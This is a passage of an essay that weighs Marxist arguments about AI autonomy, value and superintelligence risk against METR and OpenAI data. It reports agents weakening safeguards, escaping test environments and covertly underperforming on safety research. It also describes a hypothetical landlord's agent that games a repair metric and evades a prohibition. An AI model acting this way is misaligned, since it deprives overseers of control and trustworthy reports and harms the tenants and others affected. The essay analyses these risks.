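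Pasquinelli said in the lecture that language models were already "increasingly struggling to generate consistent outputs" because of collapse. This was a prediction about capabilities as well as a metaphor, and the prediction has not held up. Developers now use synthetic data on purpose. According to gentic.news, Microsoft's small model Phi-4 beat GPT-4o on science and mathematics tests after training mostly on text that GPT-4o had generated. In the year since the lecture, models have become much more capable, although the web contains more AI text than ever. Models may still make writing more uniform, which is a reasonable worry, but a model can write uniform prose and be very good at research or strategy.

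Even if model collapse were unavoidable, it would affect only the training of later models. An existing model wouldn't get worse if people stopped writing. It would gradually go out of date, but in the meantime an agent running on it could still act.

### A state, a firm and a parasite

Suppose that AI will always need people, if only to repair the power lines. The upkeep argument would still require that anything dependent on people be unable to act independently of them or against them, and there are plenty of counterexamples to that.

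In the early 1930s the Soviet state depended on peasants for the grain that fed its cities and helped pay for imported machinery, yet it took so much grain from them that millions of people starved. Carnegie Steel needed steelworkers, but it could replace the ones it employed. In 1892 it locked out the workforce at its mill in Homestead, Pennsylvania, and restarted production with replacements under the protection of the state militia.

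*Sacculina*, a barnacle that parasitises crabs, is even more dependent. It spreads through the crab's body like a root, feeds on it and stops it from reproducing. The crab then looks after the parasite's eggs as if they were its own. *Sacculina* could not live or breed without crabs, but this dependence protects the crab's interests only in that the parasite has to keep it alive for a while.

A defender of Pasquinelli could object that states and firms consist of people. The Soviet state took the grain by sending officials and soldiers, any of whom might have refused. The sixteenth-century French writer Étienne de La Boétie argued that a tyrant would fall as soon as the people stopped serving him. On this view, the state had no power of its own, and some people were using their power over others.

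This is a fair point about states, but it makes AI look more independent by comparison. When an agent sends an instruction to delete a file or transfer money, ordinary software carries it out, and no official has the chance to refuse. The objection doesn't apply to the parasite either, because it isn't made up of the crabs it lives on. It has no plans or goals in the ordinary sense, so it isn't an example of operational autonomy, but it shows that something can depend entirely on a host and still harm it.

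Dependence can give people leverage over an AI system. For example, electricians who keep a data centre running could switch it off. Their success would depend on whether they know that something is wrong, whether they can act together, and whether the owner can replace them or move the system elsewhere. Leverage may also come too late to prevent harm. A nuclear submarine has to return to port for food after about three months, but it could fire a missile in the first week.

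So dependence matters to safety only as one possible means of control, which people would have to organise and maintain. It doesn't show that an AI system can't have goals of its own or pursue them over a long period.

### How long agents can work unaided

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) gives METR's latest measurements of the operational autonomy of AI agents. In March 2025 the best models had a time horizon of about an hour, meaning they succeeded half the time at tasks that take a skilled person an hour. In November 2026 public models reached up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers. The horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, or roughly tenfold per year.

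METR estimates the horizon by fitting a curve to a model's successes and failures. If a task takes a skilled person t hours, the curve gives the model's chance of success as

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where h is the horizon and β says how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is 50%. Suppose that h is 27 hours and β is 1. The model would then have an 80% chance at tasks of about 7 hours, but for a 99% chance the task could take no more than 16 minutes. Someone who wanted an agent to run a company would care a lot about that second figure.

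There are other reasons to be cautious about time horizons. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that uncertainty in how long people take changed the doubling time by less than 10% but could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 either way. An error of that size would mean that a horizon of 27 hours could really be anything from 12 to 62, so the trend is more trustworthy than any single figure.

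Models are also weaker at tasks where success is a matter of judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

OpenAI has published figures from its own research, where the tasks are messier than those in a test. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the company's estimates of how often agents finished a task without human help:

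| Task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Would take a person 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Would take a person 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success rates also varied by type of work between August and October, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that makes a finished model available to users. OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents, so the rise doesn't measure ability alone. Fortune (2026) reported in September that more than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours had needed a person to intervene at least once.

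The writer Ramez Naam thinks that figures like these undermine the more dramatic forecasts. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), he calculates that, at 80% success, the task lengths inferred from test scores are 33 times longer than those OpenAI's agents manage in practice. For Google the ratio is 41. This is good evidence that tests exaggerate how much work we can safely hand over today. But Naam's argument is about how fast autonomy is growing, whereas Pasquinelli denies that machines can have it at all. An agent that finishes nearly half of its two-to-four-hour research tasks without help already has some operational autonomy, even though it depends on OpenAI for all its computing.

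Agents have also acted against the wishes of the company they depend on. EconoTimes mentions a report by OpenAI that two of its coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag bad behaviour by AI. EconoTimes also reports that California has sued the company over at least 80 incidents in which agents escaped from testing environments. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI found that its GPT-6 Astra model did worse work on some safety research without disclosing it. None of these agents could have kept running without the company's data centres.

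### Machines that improve machines

Pasquinelli's own phrase for machine learning, "the automation of automation", seems to suggest machines that need people less and less. Taken literally, it doesn't imply that machines can improve themselves, because a network that has learned to translate can't necessarily design a better network. But designing a learning algorithm is also a task, and a model can learn from researchers' long record of attempts and results. If the automation of automation is possible, it would be strange if it excluded this one kind of design.

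Marx described an earlier version of this change in *Capital*, where he writes that large industry stood on its own feet only when it began "to construct machines by machines". Craftsmen had made the first machines largely by hand and couldn't shape big iron parts accurately enough. The sliding rest, which Babbage had used as an example, solved this problem. A good lathe could then cut the screws for a more accurate lathe. Each generation of machines helped improve the next, but the lathes weren't improving themselves, because people still decided what to build.

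AI research has already gone further than this. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had an "automated research intern", which can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. People at the company still set the priorities, judge the results and decide whether to train or release a larger system. But in a survey that EconoTimes describes, the median researcher would give up 40% of the team's staff rather than lose their AI agents.

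The best outside estimate of the overall effect comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the summary by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), METR estimates that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, but would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. METR guesses that about 80% of the acceleration is due to AI, which implies a speed-up of about 1.7 times from AI alone. These figures are hard to check because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The Epoch AI study, in which models failed to match a human training method, also gives reason to doubt that agents could do the whole job yet.

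Lifland and colleagues are forecasters who had expected slower progress. They now think that, unless there is a deliberate slowdown, a company will probably reach the point in 2027 where it would rather dismiss all its human researchers than give up its automated ones. They may well be wrong about the date. But even then, the company would still need miners, builders, electricians and chip-makers, so its AI could direct the research while depending on people for its upkeep no less than it does now.

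## Marx's theory of value and machines that could do all work

Lohmann's argument that capital always needs living labour comes from Marx's theory of value, as does the value route to the exclusion claim. Marx held that only human labour creates new value, while machines only pass on the value already in them. This may seem to imply that no machine could ever be a worker or an independent economic agent. It may also seem to imply that machines could never take over all human work, because an economy without workers would have no profits.

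### Constant capital, variable capital and surplus value

Wright (2021), in *Why Machines Don't Create Value*, explains Marx's terms with a restaurant. The owner's spending on vegetables, gas and ovens is constant capital, or c, because in Marx's theory its value reappears in the meals without growing. The vegetables pass on all their value at once, while an oven passes on a little with each meal.

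The owner's spending on wages is variable capital (v), because the cooks and waiters can add more value than they are paid. If wages are $1,000 a day and the staff add $1,800 of value, the extra $800 is surplus value (s), which Marx considers the source of profit. The value of the meals is c + v + s, and the rate of profit is s/(c + v).

Marx expected machinery to increase c relative to v. Suppose an economy always lays out 100 units of capital, and its workers always produce as much surplus value as they receive in wages:

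| | c | v | s | Rate of profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some machinery | 80 | 20 | 20 | 20% |
| A lot of machinery | 95 | 5 | 5 | 5% |
| No workers | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

Liu (2025) points out in *What is the Future of Work in the Generative AI Era?* that Marx blamed the falling rate of profit on the growing share of machinery in production, while the earlier economist David Ricardo had blamed rising wages.

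Employers could slow the fall in the rate of profit by cutting wages, but only to a limited extent. The workers in the middle row add 10 units of value in total, so even if they did the same work for nothing, the surplus would be 10 and the rate 10/95, or about 10.5%. Machines may also get cheaper, which lowers c, and economists still disagree about whether the rate of profit tends to fall. But if Marx's theory of value is right, the rate must be zero in an economy with no workers.

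None of this limits how much the machines can produce. If the economy in the top row makes 100 cars with a total value of 120 units, each car is worth 1.2. The economy without workers might make 10,000 cars with a total value of 100, so each would be worth 0.01 and there would be no profit. The figures in the table would be the same even if its machines also designed the cars, ran the factories and negotiated with suppliers.

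### Would capitalists stop before profits disappeared?

A defender of the value route could accept this and reply that nobody will build machines that destroy profits. But the zero in the table applies to a whole economy, and the calculation for an individual firm is very different.

In the third volume of *Capital*, Marx argues that capital keeps moving into the more profitable industries until they all earn about the same rate of profit. Suppose one firm has no workers and 100 units of constant capital, while another has 60 units of constant capital and spends 40 on wages, and its workers produce 40 units of surplus value. Together the firms have 200 units of capital and 40 units of surplus value, so each ends up with a profit of 20. The automated firm sells goods worth 100 for 120, and the other sells goods worth 140 for 120. The automated firm's 20% profit therefore comes from surplus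 value produced by the other firm's workers.

A firm that automates before its rivals makes extra profit for a while, since its costs fall and it can still sell at the old price. Every firm therefore has a reason to automate, even if they would all lose their profits once everyone had done it. On this theory, profits disappear only after the machines have arrived, so that loss can't be what stops them from arriving. Governments also build things for reasons other than profit, as they did in the 1940s with computers for codebreaking and gunnery. And a superintelligent system could exist while billions of people still had jobs, in which case the rate of profit wouldn't be zero.

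Liu takes another obstacle to full automation from Marx. People who lose their jobs to machines have to compete for the remaining work, which keeps wages low and gives firms less reason to buy expensive robots. This argument is sensible for expensive robots. It is weaker for models that can label a piece of text for a fraction of a cent, because people can't live for long on wages that don't cover food and shelter.

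### Why only people?

Marx's critics have long complained that he assumes the special status of labour. One of them, Gil Schaeffer, wrote that Marx "keeps two sets of accounting books", one for labour and another for machines. Wright mentions a related objection, that we could measure costs in oil or corn just as well as in labour. If producing a barrel of oil uses up half a barrel, counting the oil that goes into equipment and transport, then oil, like labour, yields more than its production uses up. We could call the difference "surplus oil value" and trace all profit to it.

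Wright's own defence of Marx depends on people's ability to change how they work. He imagines a taxi driver in a closed box, who takes spoken instructions and card payments. The company replaces the driver with a robot that drives just as well and costs exactly as much as the driver's wages. Profits stay the same, so the robot seems to create as much surplus value as the driver did. Wright replies that the test is too short. When demand for restaurant deliveries grows, human drivers notice and start carrying meals between fares, while the robots carry on as before. On his reading, Marx was explaining changes in profit, which come from people working harder or finding smarter ways to work.

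But Wright limits this claim to machines "as of today", meaning 2021. He expects that more capable machines could produce surplus value for a time, as "hybrid capital", and that the distinction between human and machine labour will probably dissolve eventually. That distinction has already become less clear. An AI agent with access to a delivery company's orders could spot a new source of demand, and Claude's 3SUM algorithm is a smarter way of working that no person had found.

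Ross (2023), in *The Relevance of Marx's Value Theory in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, thinks Wright has misunderstood Marx by confusing an increase in output with an increase in profit. Einstein's theory of relativity eventually made industry far more productive, but he worked it out in his spare time. Ross says that, for Marx, Einstein contributed to profits only through his paid job at the patent office. (A stricter Marxist might not even count that, since the office belonged to the Swiss state and not to a capitalist.)

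Ross bases the special status of labour on competition. Suppose a robot makes goods over its lifetime that sell for more than the robot cost. Other firms will get the same robot, output will rise, and the price will fall until the robot's product is worth no more than the robot. Workers are different because they own no means of production and have to accept a wage below the value they add. Firms also can't manufacture more workers whenever workers are profitable, which helps Ross's case, though he doesn't put it this way.

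He then considers a robot that can reproduce itself. It works ten hours a day, spends four of them on its own maintenance and reproduction, and makes a widget in the other six. Since the robot costs nothing to produce, Ross argues that competition will drive the price of a widget to zero. The owner gets a surplus product, the widgets, but no surplus value. The example goes a little too far, because somebody would charge for the metal and energy the widgets need. But the distinction between a surplus product and surplus value is a good one, and it is very damaging to the value route, because an owner who can't sell the widgets at a profit still has them. If the robots made weapons or did scientific research instead, their owner could become extremely powerful without making any profit.

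Marxists face a difficult choice in explaining why only people create value. Wright attributes it to an ability, which a machine might acquire, while Ross attributes it to a position in the market, which puts no limit on what a machine can do.

### Caffentzis and the power to refuse

George Caffentzis's *In Letters of Blood and Fire* (2013) combines the two kinds of reason. Caffentzis belongs to the autonomist tradition, which puts workers' own struggles at the centre of Marxism. The book reprints his 1997 essay *Why Machines Cannot Create Value*, in which he recalls experts telling his generation that machines would soon do most of the work and that the problem would be how to fill their leisure time. He wanted to know why the experts had been so wrong.

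Caffentzis starts from Turing's work on computation. If a machine can in principle carry out any procedure that we can specify exactly, then no skill is unique to people, and so a special human skill can't explain why human labour creates value and the work of machines does not. Caffentzis attributes the difference to workers' ability to refuse. Unlike a lathe, workers might go slow, strike or leave, so an employer has to get work out of them.

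This version of the value route begins by dropping any claim that there are limits to what machines can do. Wright also raises two objections to it. The weak one is that machines stop working too, since they break down and some switch themselves off when they overheat. But better pay can end a strike, and it can't restart an overheated motor. His stronger objection is that refusal explains why workers sometimes produce no value, but not why only workers produce value when they agree to work.

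Caffentzis thinks the ability to refuse work makes labour a source of value, and a machine might one day have that ability. AI models already turn down some requests because their developers trained them to. GPT-6 Astra's undisclosed poor work on safety research is closer to a go-slow than to a breakdown, especially as OpenAI connected it with the model's ethical doubts. But the model can't resign, and OpenAI can retrain it, which is a power no employer has over a striker. A later system that could hold out for better terms, and that its owner couldn't retrain, would meet Caffentzis's condition. This possibility shouldn't be reassuring, because the owner couldn't fully control such a machine.

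The blogger Sandwichman (2016), in *Post Post Work Post*, defends Caffentzis by pointing out that robots don't want time off. They neither have nor want autonomy, so they can't create value by giving up part of it. Sandwichman calls them "already dead". This is true of a welding robot, but less obviously true of an agent that has spent thousands of steps pursuing a goal. An order to stop would frustrate that goal, whether or not the agent felt anything.

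### A capitalism without people

Dyer-Witheford, Kjøsen and Steinhoff (2019), in *Inhuman Power*, go further and ask whether a machine could be a worker in Marx's full sense. Khreiche (2020), in *Book Review*, explains that they disagree both with critics who play down AI by pointing to the people who still work behind it and with optimists who hope to take over the technology for socialism. Most of the book is about existing AI, which they expect to become part of the economy's infrastructure, as railways did. The third chapter is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a machine that could do almost any intellectual task, including ones nobody built it for.

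Atle Mikkola Kjøsen had already worked on this idea alone. In a 2021 issue of *New Proposals* that he edited with Steinhoff, they describe his earlier work as applying Marx's theory of value to a future with androids. He published this work in 2018 as a German article, *Träumen Androiden vom Mehrwert?* ("Do Androids Dream of Surplus Value?").

Marx thought that only human beings could labour. In *Capital*, he says that the worst architect is better than the best bee because the architect builds the structure in the mind before building it in reality. *Marxism and Artificial Intelligence*, a review of the book by Kjøsen and his co-authors, summarises their response. They argue that animals think more like us than Marx wanted to believe, and that we would call AlphaGo's most surprising moves creative if a person had made them. They don't conclude that AlphaGo labours, because it can only play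 Go. They think generality distinguishes human labour, and that an AGI would have it too.

The three argue that an AGI would not create value merely by labouring, because for Marx value also depends on social relations. A wage worker is legally free to sell their labour-power (their capacity to work) and is also "free" of any other means of making a living. An AGI that a company buys meets neither condition, so it remains fixed capital like any other machine. But an AGI that had legal control of itself, owned nothing else and had to buy its electricity and computing on the market would need a wage to keep running. It could then be variable capital, and its employer could draw surplus value from it.

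Such workers could replace people altogether. They would spend their wages on power, computing and repairs. Firms would sell them these things and sell machines to each other. The economy would still have wages, commodities and profits, but no people. Khreiche quotes the book's suggestion that humanity might turn out to be "outdated hardware" for running capitalism.

Kjøsen gives up only Marx's premise that labour is exclusively human. He keeps the rest of the theory, including the claim that an owned machine creates no value, so much of the orthodox reply doesn't contradict his position. Ross shows that privately owned, self-reproducing robots are more like slaves than wage workers, and says that slaves produce no surplus value either, whatever their abilities. Kjøsen can agree with both points. Socialist Studies' *The Night Shift* credits Kjøsen with the point that even sophisticated robots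 are dead labour, and concludes that a world in which self-replicating robots did all the necessary work would have no surplus value and would not be capitalist. That conclusion may be right about owned robots, but it gives the resulting society a different name without showing that it couldn't exist.

An orthodox Marxist could still insist that value is by definition a relation between human beings. Wright calls this response dogmatic, since the question is whether human labour alone is the source of profit. I doubt that much about machines depends on the answer. Two copies of one model could do the accounts in the same office at the same running cost, one owned by the company and the other legally free and paying for its own computing out of its wages. On Kjøsen's theory, the free copy creates value and the owned copy doesn't, although their accounts are equally good.

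Kjøsen's scenario also has a more practical difficulty. A company that owned an AGI would have no reason to free it and then pay it wages. Capitalists as a group might need machine wage workers to keep profits going, but each of them would rather own the machine. Slaveholders didn't usually free the people they owned in order to hire them. Machines would therefore probably become wage workers only if the law changed, or if they escaped their owners and earned enough to pay for their own computing.

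A machine does not have to create value to be an independent economic agent. In Marx's theory, landlords and shareholders create no value by owning things, yet they buy, sell, invest and go to court. *Marxism and Artificial Intelligence* suggests that machines could take the role of capital as well as labour, and gives high-frequency trading as an example. It reports that people carried out only about 10% of share trading in 2018. Those trading programs had narrow instructions, but a more capable agent could run an investment fund for years without producing any value in Marx's sense.

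### Steinhoff on who is becoming autonomous

In *Critiquing the New Autonomy of Immaterial Labour*, Steinhoff (2019) studies the people who make AI in order to criticise post-operaismo, the branch of Italian Marxism to which Negri belongs. Its followers hold that "immaterial labour", which produces things such as knowledge and communication, is gaining a new autonomy. In their view, workers organise this labour themselves, and capital can only capture the results. If this were true anywhere, it should be true of the highly skilled people who build machine learning systems.

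Steinhoff used company and industry documents and interviews with workers and managers. He wrote a history of the AI industry, analysed who owns and controls it, and followed the work from preparing data to building a model and putting it into use. At each stage, he looked at how firms controlled the work and how far they could automate it. One example is Google's AutoML, software that automates part of model design.

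He concluded that work in the AI industry remains under capital's control and that capital, not labour, is becoming more autonomous. Post-operaismo, he writes, "mistakes obsolescence for autonomy". In the same way, a hand-loom weaver of the 1830s, working at home without a foreman, might have looked independent of the factory while factories were ceasing to need weavers. *Inhuman Power* similarly predicts that data scientists and low-paid data cleaners may both be "working themselves out of a job".

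Interviews in one industry in the late 2010s are modest evidence for a claim about capital in general. Negri's followers could also point out that highly paid AI researchers had a great deal of bargaining power at the time. But later events fit Steinhoff's account better than Negri's view that labour is winning its independence. Many of OpenAI's researchers would now rather lose colleagues than their AI agents.

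Steinhoff uses "autonomy" to mean capital's independence from workers, not the operational autonomy of an AI system. The owner of an automatic car wash, for example, depends on very few workers, but the car wash has no goals. His finding therefore doesn't show that autonomous AI agents are coming, but it is evidence against the idea that capital's dependence on labour will hold automation back. If Marx is right about value, firms that stop depending on labour also lose the source of their profits, yet Steinhoff's evidence suggests that they are trying to do it anyway.

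### Noonan's case against building superintelligence

The philosopher Jeffrey Noonan shows that a Marxist can reject superintelligence without calling it impossible. *Marxist Transhumanism?* (Noonan, 2021) replies to people who want to combine Marxism with transhumanism, the movement to overcome human biological limits through technology. Noonan says that we can no longer exclude the scientific possibility of a superintelligent computer, but he objects that pursuing one conflicts with the aims of socialism.

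Noonan bases this on human needs. We get ill, depend on each other and have to share limited resources, and in his reading of Marx these needs also create the bonds that make life worthwhile. Socialism is a way of meeting them fairly. Transhumanists, as he understands them, want to escape these needs altogether. A being without such needs would have no use for socialism or any other theory of how people should live together.

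Noonan considers the reply that socialists could pursue a fairer society now and superintelligence later. He thinks this would make sense only if superintelligence were good for people, and he sees no reason to expect that. A being with needs and powers so unlike ours would probably be indifferent to us at best, and at worst would remove us as a nuisance. He agrees with Bostrom on this, although their politics are very different.

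Steinhoff takes the opposite view in the same journal issue, arguing that Marxism has always been transhumanist because it treats human nature as something people can change. In their introduction to New Proposals, he and Kjøsen want Marxists to engage with transhumanism to separate it from its "blindly capitalist trajectory". The two sides disagree about what to aim for, and neither position depends on superintelligence being impossible.

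Noonan's argument is weakest on timing. He writes that superintelligence won't emerge within decades and probably not within centuries, while politics is about people's needs now. But he has in mind a godlike being that can think objects into existence. A system could outperform people in science, strategy and persuasion with much less power than that, and some forecasters expect AI to take over most AI research within a few years. If they are even roughly right, whether to build such a system is already a political question of the kind Noonan cares about, and his worry about its indifference to human needs becomes more urgent.

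## Superintelligence described as alienated labour

Noonan fears that people might build something powerful that does not care about them. Under the redescription claim, such a machine would still be alienated labour, the past work of many people turned against them, even if it could outthink everyone and act on its own.

Marxists who write about AI often combine alienation with two of Marx's later ideas, fetishism and capital as an "automatic subject". These ideas lead to different conclusions about how dangerous a machine could be.

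### The product as a hostile power

In the *Economic and Philosophical Manuscripts of 1844*, Marx starts from what he takes to be an economic fact, that workers become poorer the more wealth they produce. All work puts labour into an object, a process he calls objectification. A carpenter who makes herself a chair has objectified her labour and is better off for it. Alienation occurs when the product belongs to somebody else and adds to that person's power over the maker. Marx compares it to religion, in which the more people put into God, the less they keep in themselves.

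A freelance translator may be in this position today. She publishes her translations and a company trains a model on them, so each good translation makes the model slightly better at replacing her. Her clients then offer her half the old rate to correct the model's drafts.

Marx then asks whose power this is. He rejects the gods and nature, because "only man himself can be this alien power over man". That is right about the translator, since the company and the clients hold the power over her. But it is awkward for the redescription claim, because a superintelligent agent that defied everyone, including its owner, would not be one person's power over another.

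### Fetishism and the automatic subject

The power Marx describes in *Capital* is less personal. People produce goods separately and come into contact only when they exchange them, so their relations with each other look like relations between the goods. Fetishism is mistaking the value of goods for a natural property like weight, when Marx says it has "absolutely no connexion with their physical properties". For example, if a ton of iron has long exchanged for two ounces of gold, the two seem equal in value by nature, just as a pound of iron and a pound of gold are equal in weight.

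Marx thought that explaining this would not make it go away. He says that the movements of goods "rule the producers instead of being ruled by them". A weaver who has read *Capital* will still go bankrupt if the price of linen collapses. Marx compares his discovery to the discovery of the gases in air, which left the atmosphere unchanged. He expects the power of goods over their producers to end only when freely associated people run production by a common plan.

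Marx introduces the "automatic subject" a few chapters later. Someone who sells corn to buy clothes can stop once she has the clothes, but a merchant who buys cotton for £100 and sells it for £110 has no such stopping point, because he has as much reason to increase the £110 as he had to increase the £100. Marx writes as if value were increasing itself. In German he calls it an "automatic subject", though the older English translation has only "an automatically active character". He adds that the capitalist is "capital personified and endowed with consciousness and a will".

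Scholars disagree about how literally to take the phrase "automatic subject". Bensch, in *Zum „Automatischen Subjekt“*, insists that Marx chose it deliberately and did not mean it as a metaphor or a joke. Micaloni (2024), in *Automatic subject*, takes "automatic" to mean self-moving, and thinks that capital tries to remove human subjects who compete with it for control of production. Jürgen Behre and Nadja Rakowitz, to whom Sommer and Wolf reply in *Kapital kao “automatski subjekt” i jedinstvo prikaza i kritike*, hold that Marx destroyed the idea in making it intelligible. Rebecca Carson, in Animate Assembly's entry *Capital*, likewise considers capital's agency an appearance that hides relations between people. A passage in The Charnel-House's *Capital as subject and the existence of labor* (2016) gives some support to this more cautious reading. In it, Marx mocks economists who treat past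 labour as the active party and living labour as the passive one.

This dispute matters less than one might expect, since on any of these readings capital moves only because people buy, sell, invest and go to work. Marx himself says that if the owner took the £110 out of circulation, it could lie there until doomsday without gaining a farthing.

### A landlord's agent

Suppose a landlord with 5,000 flats gives an AI agent the job of reducing the number of open repair requests. The landlord wants the repairs done, but the booking system automatically closes a request after a tenant misses two appointments, so the agent starts booking visits for when tenants are at work. Open requests fall from 900 to 200, while hundreds of boilers stay broken. When the landlord finds out and forbids this, the agent gets the same result by sending appointment notices too late.

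Fetishism explains much of this case. The AI agent can send a plumber across town because the landlord pays the plumber, and it can leave tenants in the cold because they have leases and nowhere cheaper to go. Someone who said AI had simply taken over the building would be mistaking the landlord's authority for a property of the software.

The agent's skill at planning differs from its power to command workers, as an example from Marx helps to show. In the chapter on fetishism, he imagines Robinson Crusoe alone on his island with a watch, a ledger and a pen saved from the wreck. If Robinson had also saved a bar of gold, it would weigh as much as ever but buy nothing. If he had saved a solar-powered computer with the agent on it, the agent would have no plumbers to command, but it could still beat him at chess or find a loophole in a set of rules. In this respect, the agent's ability is more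 like the gold's weight than its value. The ability came from social labour, but after training it is a physical property of the machine. The agent can also use it to gain authority that nobody meant to give, for instance by finding a password or persuading a clerk to do something.

Alienation describes the tenants' situation. The agent learned from the records of plumbers and dispatchers and from the writing of millions of people, perhaps including the tenants. It has real power over them, and knowing where that power came from does not get their flat heated. Even Marx's 1844 remark holds as long as the landlord is saving money on repairs, because the hostile power then belongs to another person.

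The remark is no longer true once the landlord tries to stop the agent and fails. *Capital* helps a little, because it describes owners as subject to the market too. But market prices always come from other people buying and selling, whereas there may be nobody who wants the boilers to stay broken. The redescription claim therefore has to go beyond what Marx wrote, because it requires a product that rules its makers without any person ruling through it.

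### Fear of AI as fear of capitalism

Several writers use the idea of fetishism in the opposite direction, to argue that fear of superintelligence is about something else. In his 2016 e-flux essay, Pasquinelli calls artificial intelligence "animism for the rich". He thinks Californian engineers who fear a machine's awakening are attributing a mind to something they don't understand, and that people often do this to avoid political problems. He writes that machine intelligence "will never be autonomous from humankind" because it is a working part of industrial planning, marketing, policing and finance. But a working part of a business can still act against its owner's wishes, as a landlord's agent can.

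Pasquinelli adds that believing in the autonomy of AI means supporting the autonomy of capital against that of society. He may be right about the belief's political effects, but bad effects would not make the belief false.

John Bellamy Foster's *The Fetishism of AI*, published in 2026 in Monthly Review, which he edits, mainly argues against the idea that nobody can stop the expansion of AI. Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta together spent $150 billion on capital investment in 2022 and planned to spend $650 billion in 2026. Foster argues that this growth looks inevitable only to people who treat AI as pure computational logic and the market as a law of nature. This is a good use of Marx's concept of fetishism, because the pace of investment depends on decisions that people could make differently.

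Foster also takes up the researcher Kate Crawford's view that those who expect AI to solve every problem and those who fear it as the greatest peril are "metaphysical twins". She says both imagine a disembodied brain, cut off from the mines, data centres and workers that AI requires. Some of them do, but a system can depend on all of these and still be dangerous. Foster does not argue that AI is harmless, and he mentions without objection the demand to pause AI development until its dangers are clearer.

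Blix and Glimmer (2025), in *Why We Fear AI*, give the most detailed account of the fear itself. One example is an oil well, which as technology can extract oil but as capital must, because a company that gives up profit loses its place in the market and an executive who does so loses the job. The industry behaves as if it had a will, but the will belongs to no one in particular. Their opening chapter, *Capital, Will, and Artificial Intelligence*, calls this "the will without a willer". People find this hard to imagine and look for someone in charge. Chatbots create a similar puzzle because no person wrote the text they produce, yet readers can't help guessing what its author meant. Blix and Glimmer suspect that people solve both puzzles at once by imagining a machine that wrote the text and has the will.

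In a well-known thought experiment, a superintelligent AI whose only aim is to make paper clips turns the whole Earth into them. Blix and Glimmer read this as a story about production for limitless profit, with capital disguised as a machine. By Marx's own distinction, though, the machine is not much like capital. A manufacturer makes paper clips for money and stops when nobody is buying, whereas the AI aims only to make clips, never sells any, and would carry on if their price collapsed. The story is about any goal that a system pursues without limit, of which profit is only one.

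Blix and Glimmer call their reading a suspicion, and they say that stories about AI can reveal as well as obscure. They also expect the same nightmare to mean different things to different classes. According to a bookshop's description of *Why We Fear AI*, an AI uprising may stand for workers' experience of "the tools we made returning as an alien and oppressive power", but also for a fear of revolution. The first meaning is close to the redescription claim, but it explains the fear rather than describing the machine.

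In *Do Androids Dream of AGI?*, Portella (2026) finds "misplaced class anxiety" in films about rebellious machines. He describes language models as "layer upon layer of alienated labor", from the badly paid workers who correct them to the writers and artists whose work companies took without permission. He ridicules the idea that alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the intended goals, is the greatest existential risk. But he does worry that society will give full control to flawed systems that are not conscious, and asks what happens if algorithms take over "without ever waking up".

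This is closer to the fear he ridicules than he seems to realise, because a system need not be conscious to pursue a goal its owner did not intend. He differs from people who fear superintelligence mainly in his low opinion of the technology. He says that models can't reason "in any meaningful sense" and sees signs that OpenAI was running out of useful training data. Within six months of his essay, Claude had found the 3SUM algorithm and, as the journalist Kai Williams reported, proved the Riemann hypothesis together with Alpöge.

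### Where a fear comes from and whether it is right

Even if fear of superintelligence expresses people's experience of capitalism, it doesn't follow that the danger is not real, as the bluntest version of the argument would conclude. A coal miner of the 1840s might have feared an explosion partly because he distrusted the owner of the mine. Whether there was gas in the seam was a separate question, which he could check by watching the flame of his safety lamp, because it changed when gas was present. His distrust also gave him a good reason to check, since an owner who saved money on ventilation made a build-up of gas more likely.

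The best reply is that the argument was never meant to prove that machines are safe, only to show that the fear is poor evidence that they are dangerous. People already live under an economic system that nobody controls, and they readily see a mind behind any fluent text. They might therefore tell stories about murderous machines whether or not such machines were possible. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating on evidence, shows what follows:

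odds of danger after = odds before × P(fear | danger) / P(fear | no danger)

If the fear would be 95% likely when the danger is real and 90% likely when it isn't, the fear multiplies the odds that the danger is real by only 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06.

Defenders can add that some people profit from the fear. Blix and Glimmer quote Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, telling a venture capital conference in 2023 that the bad case is "lights out for all of us". Saying that a product might end the world makes it sound powerful, which attracts investors, and makes a translator's wages seem minor by comparison. As an indication of the money involved, AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) reports that the grant-maker Open Philanthropy has directed $336 million to alignment research.

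This is a strong reply to anyone whose evidence is a film or the paper-clip story. But evidence that multiplies the odds by 1.06 barely changes them, and other evidence can still change them a lot. OpenAI examined what its agents did and found that they had weakened safeguards and covertly done bad work. People's feelings about capitalism didn't cause those actions. The point about money is also weaker than it sounds, because Open Philanthropy's $336 million is about a two-thousandth of what the four companies in Foster's essay planned to invest in 2026 alone.

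Some writers on the left think the danger is real and blame capitalism for it. Lachlan Ross (2021), in *Transhumanism As the Evolution of the Real Subsumption of Labour Under Capital*, sees machines that acquire speech and thought as the latest stage in the long conflict between dead and living labour. He finds the usual proposal, technical failsafes, "problematic" and would rather people kept a cautious distance from the technology, though he admits that this becomes harder as machines take forms that "resist being quarantined and mastered".

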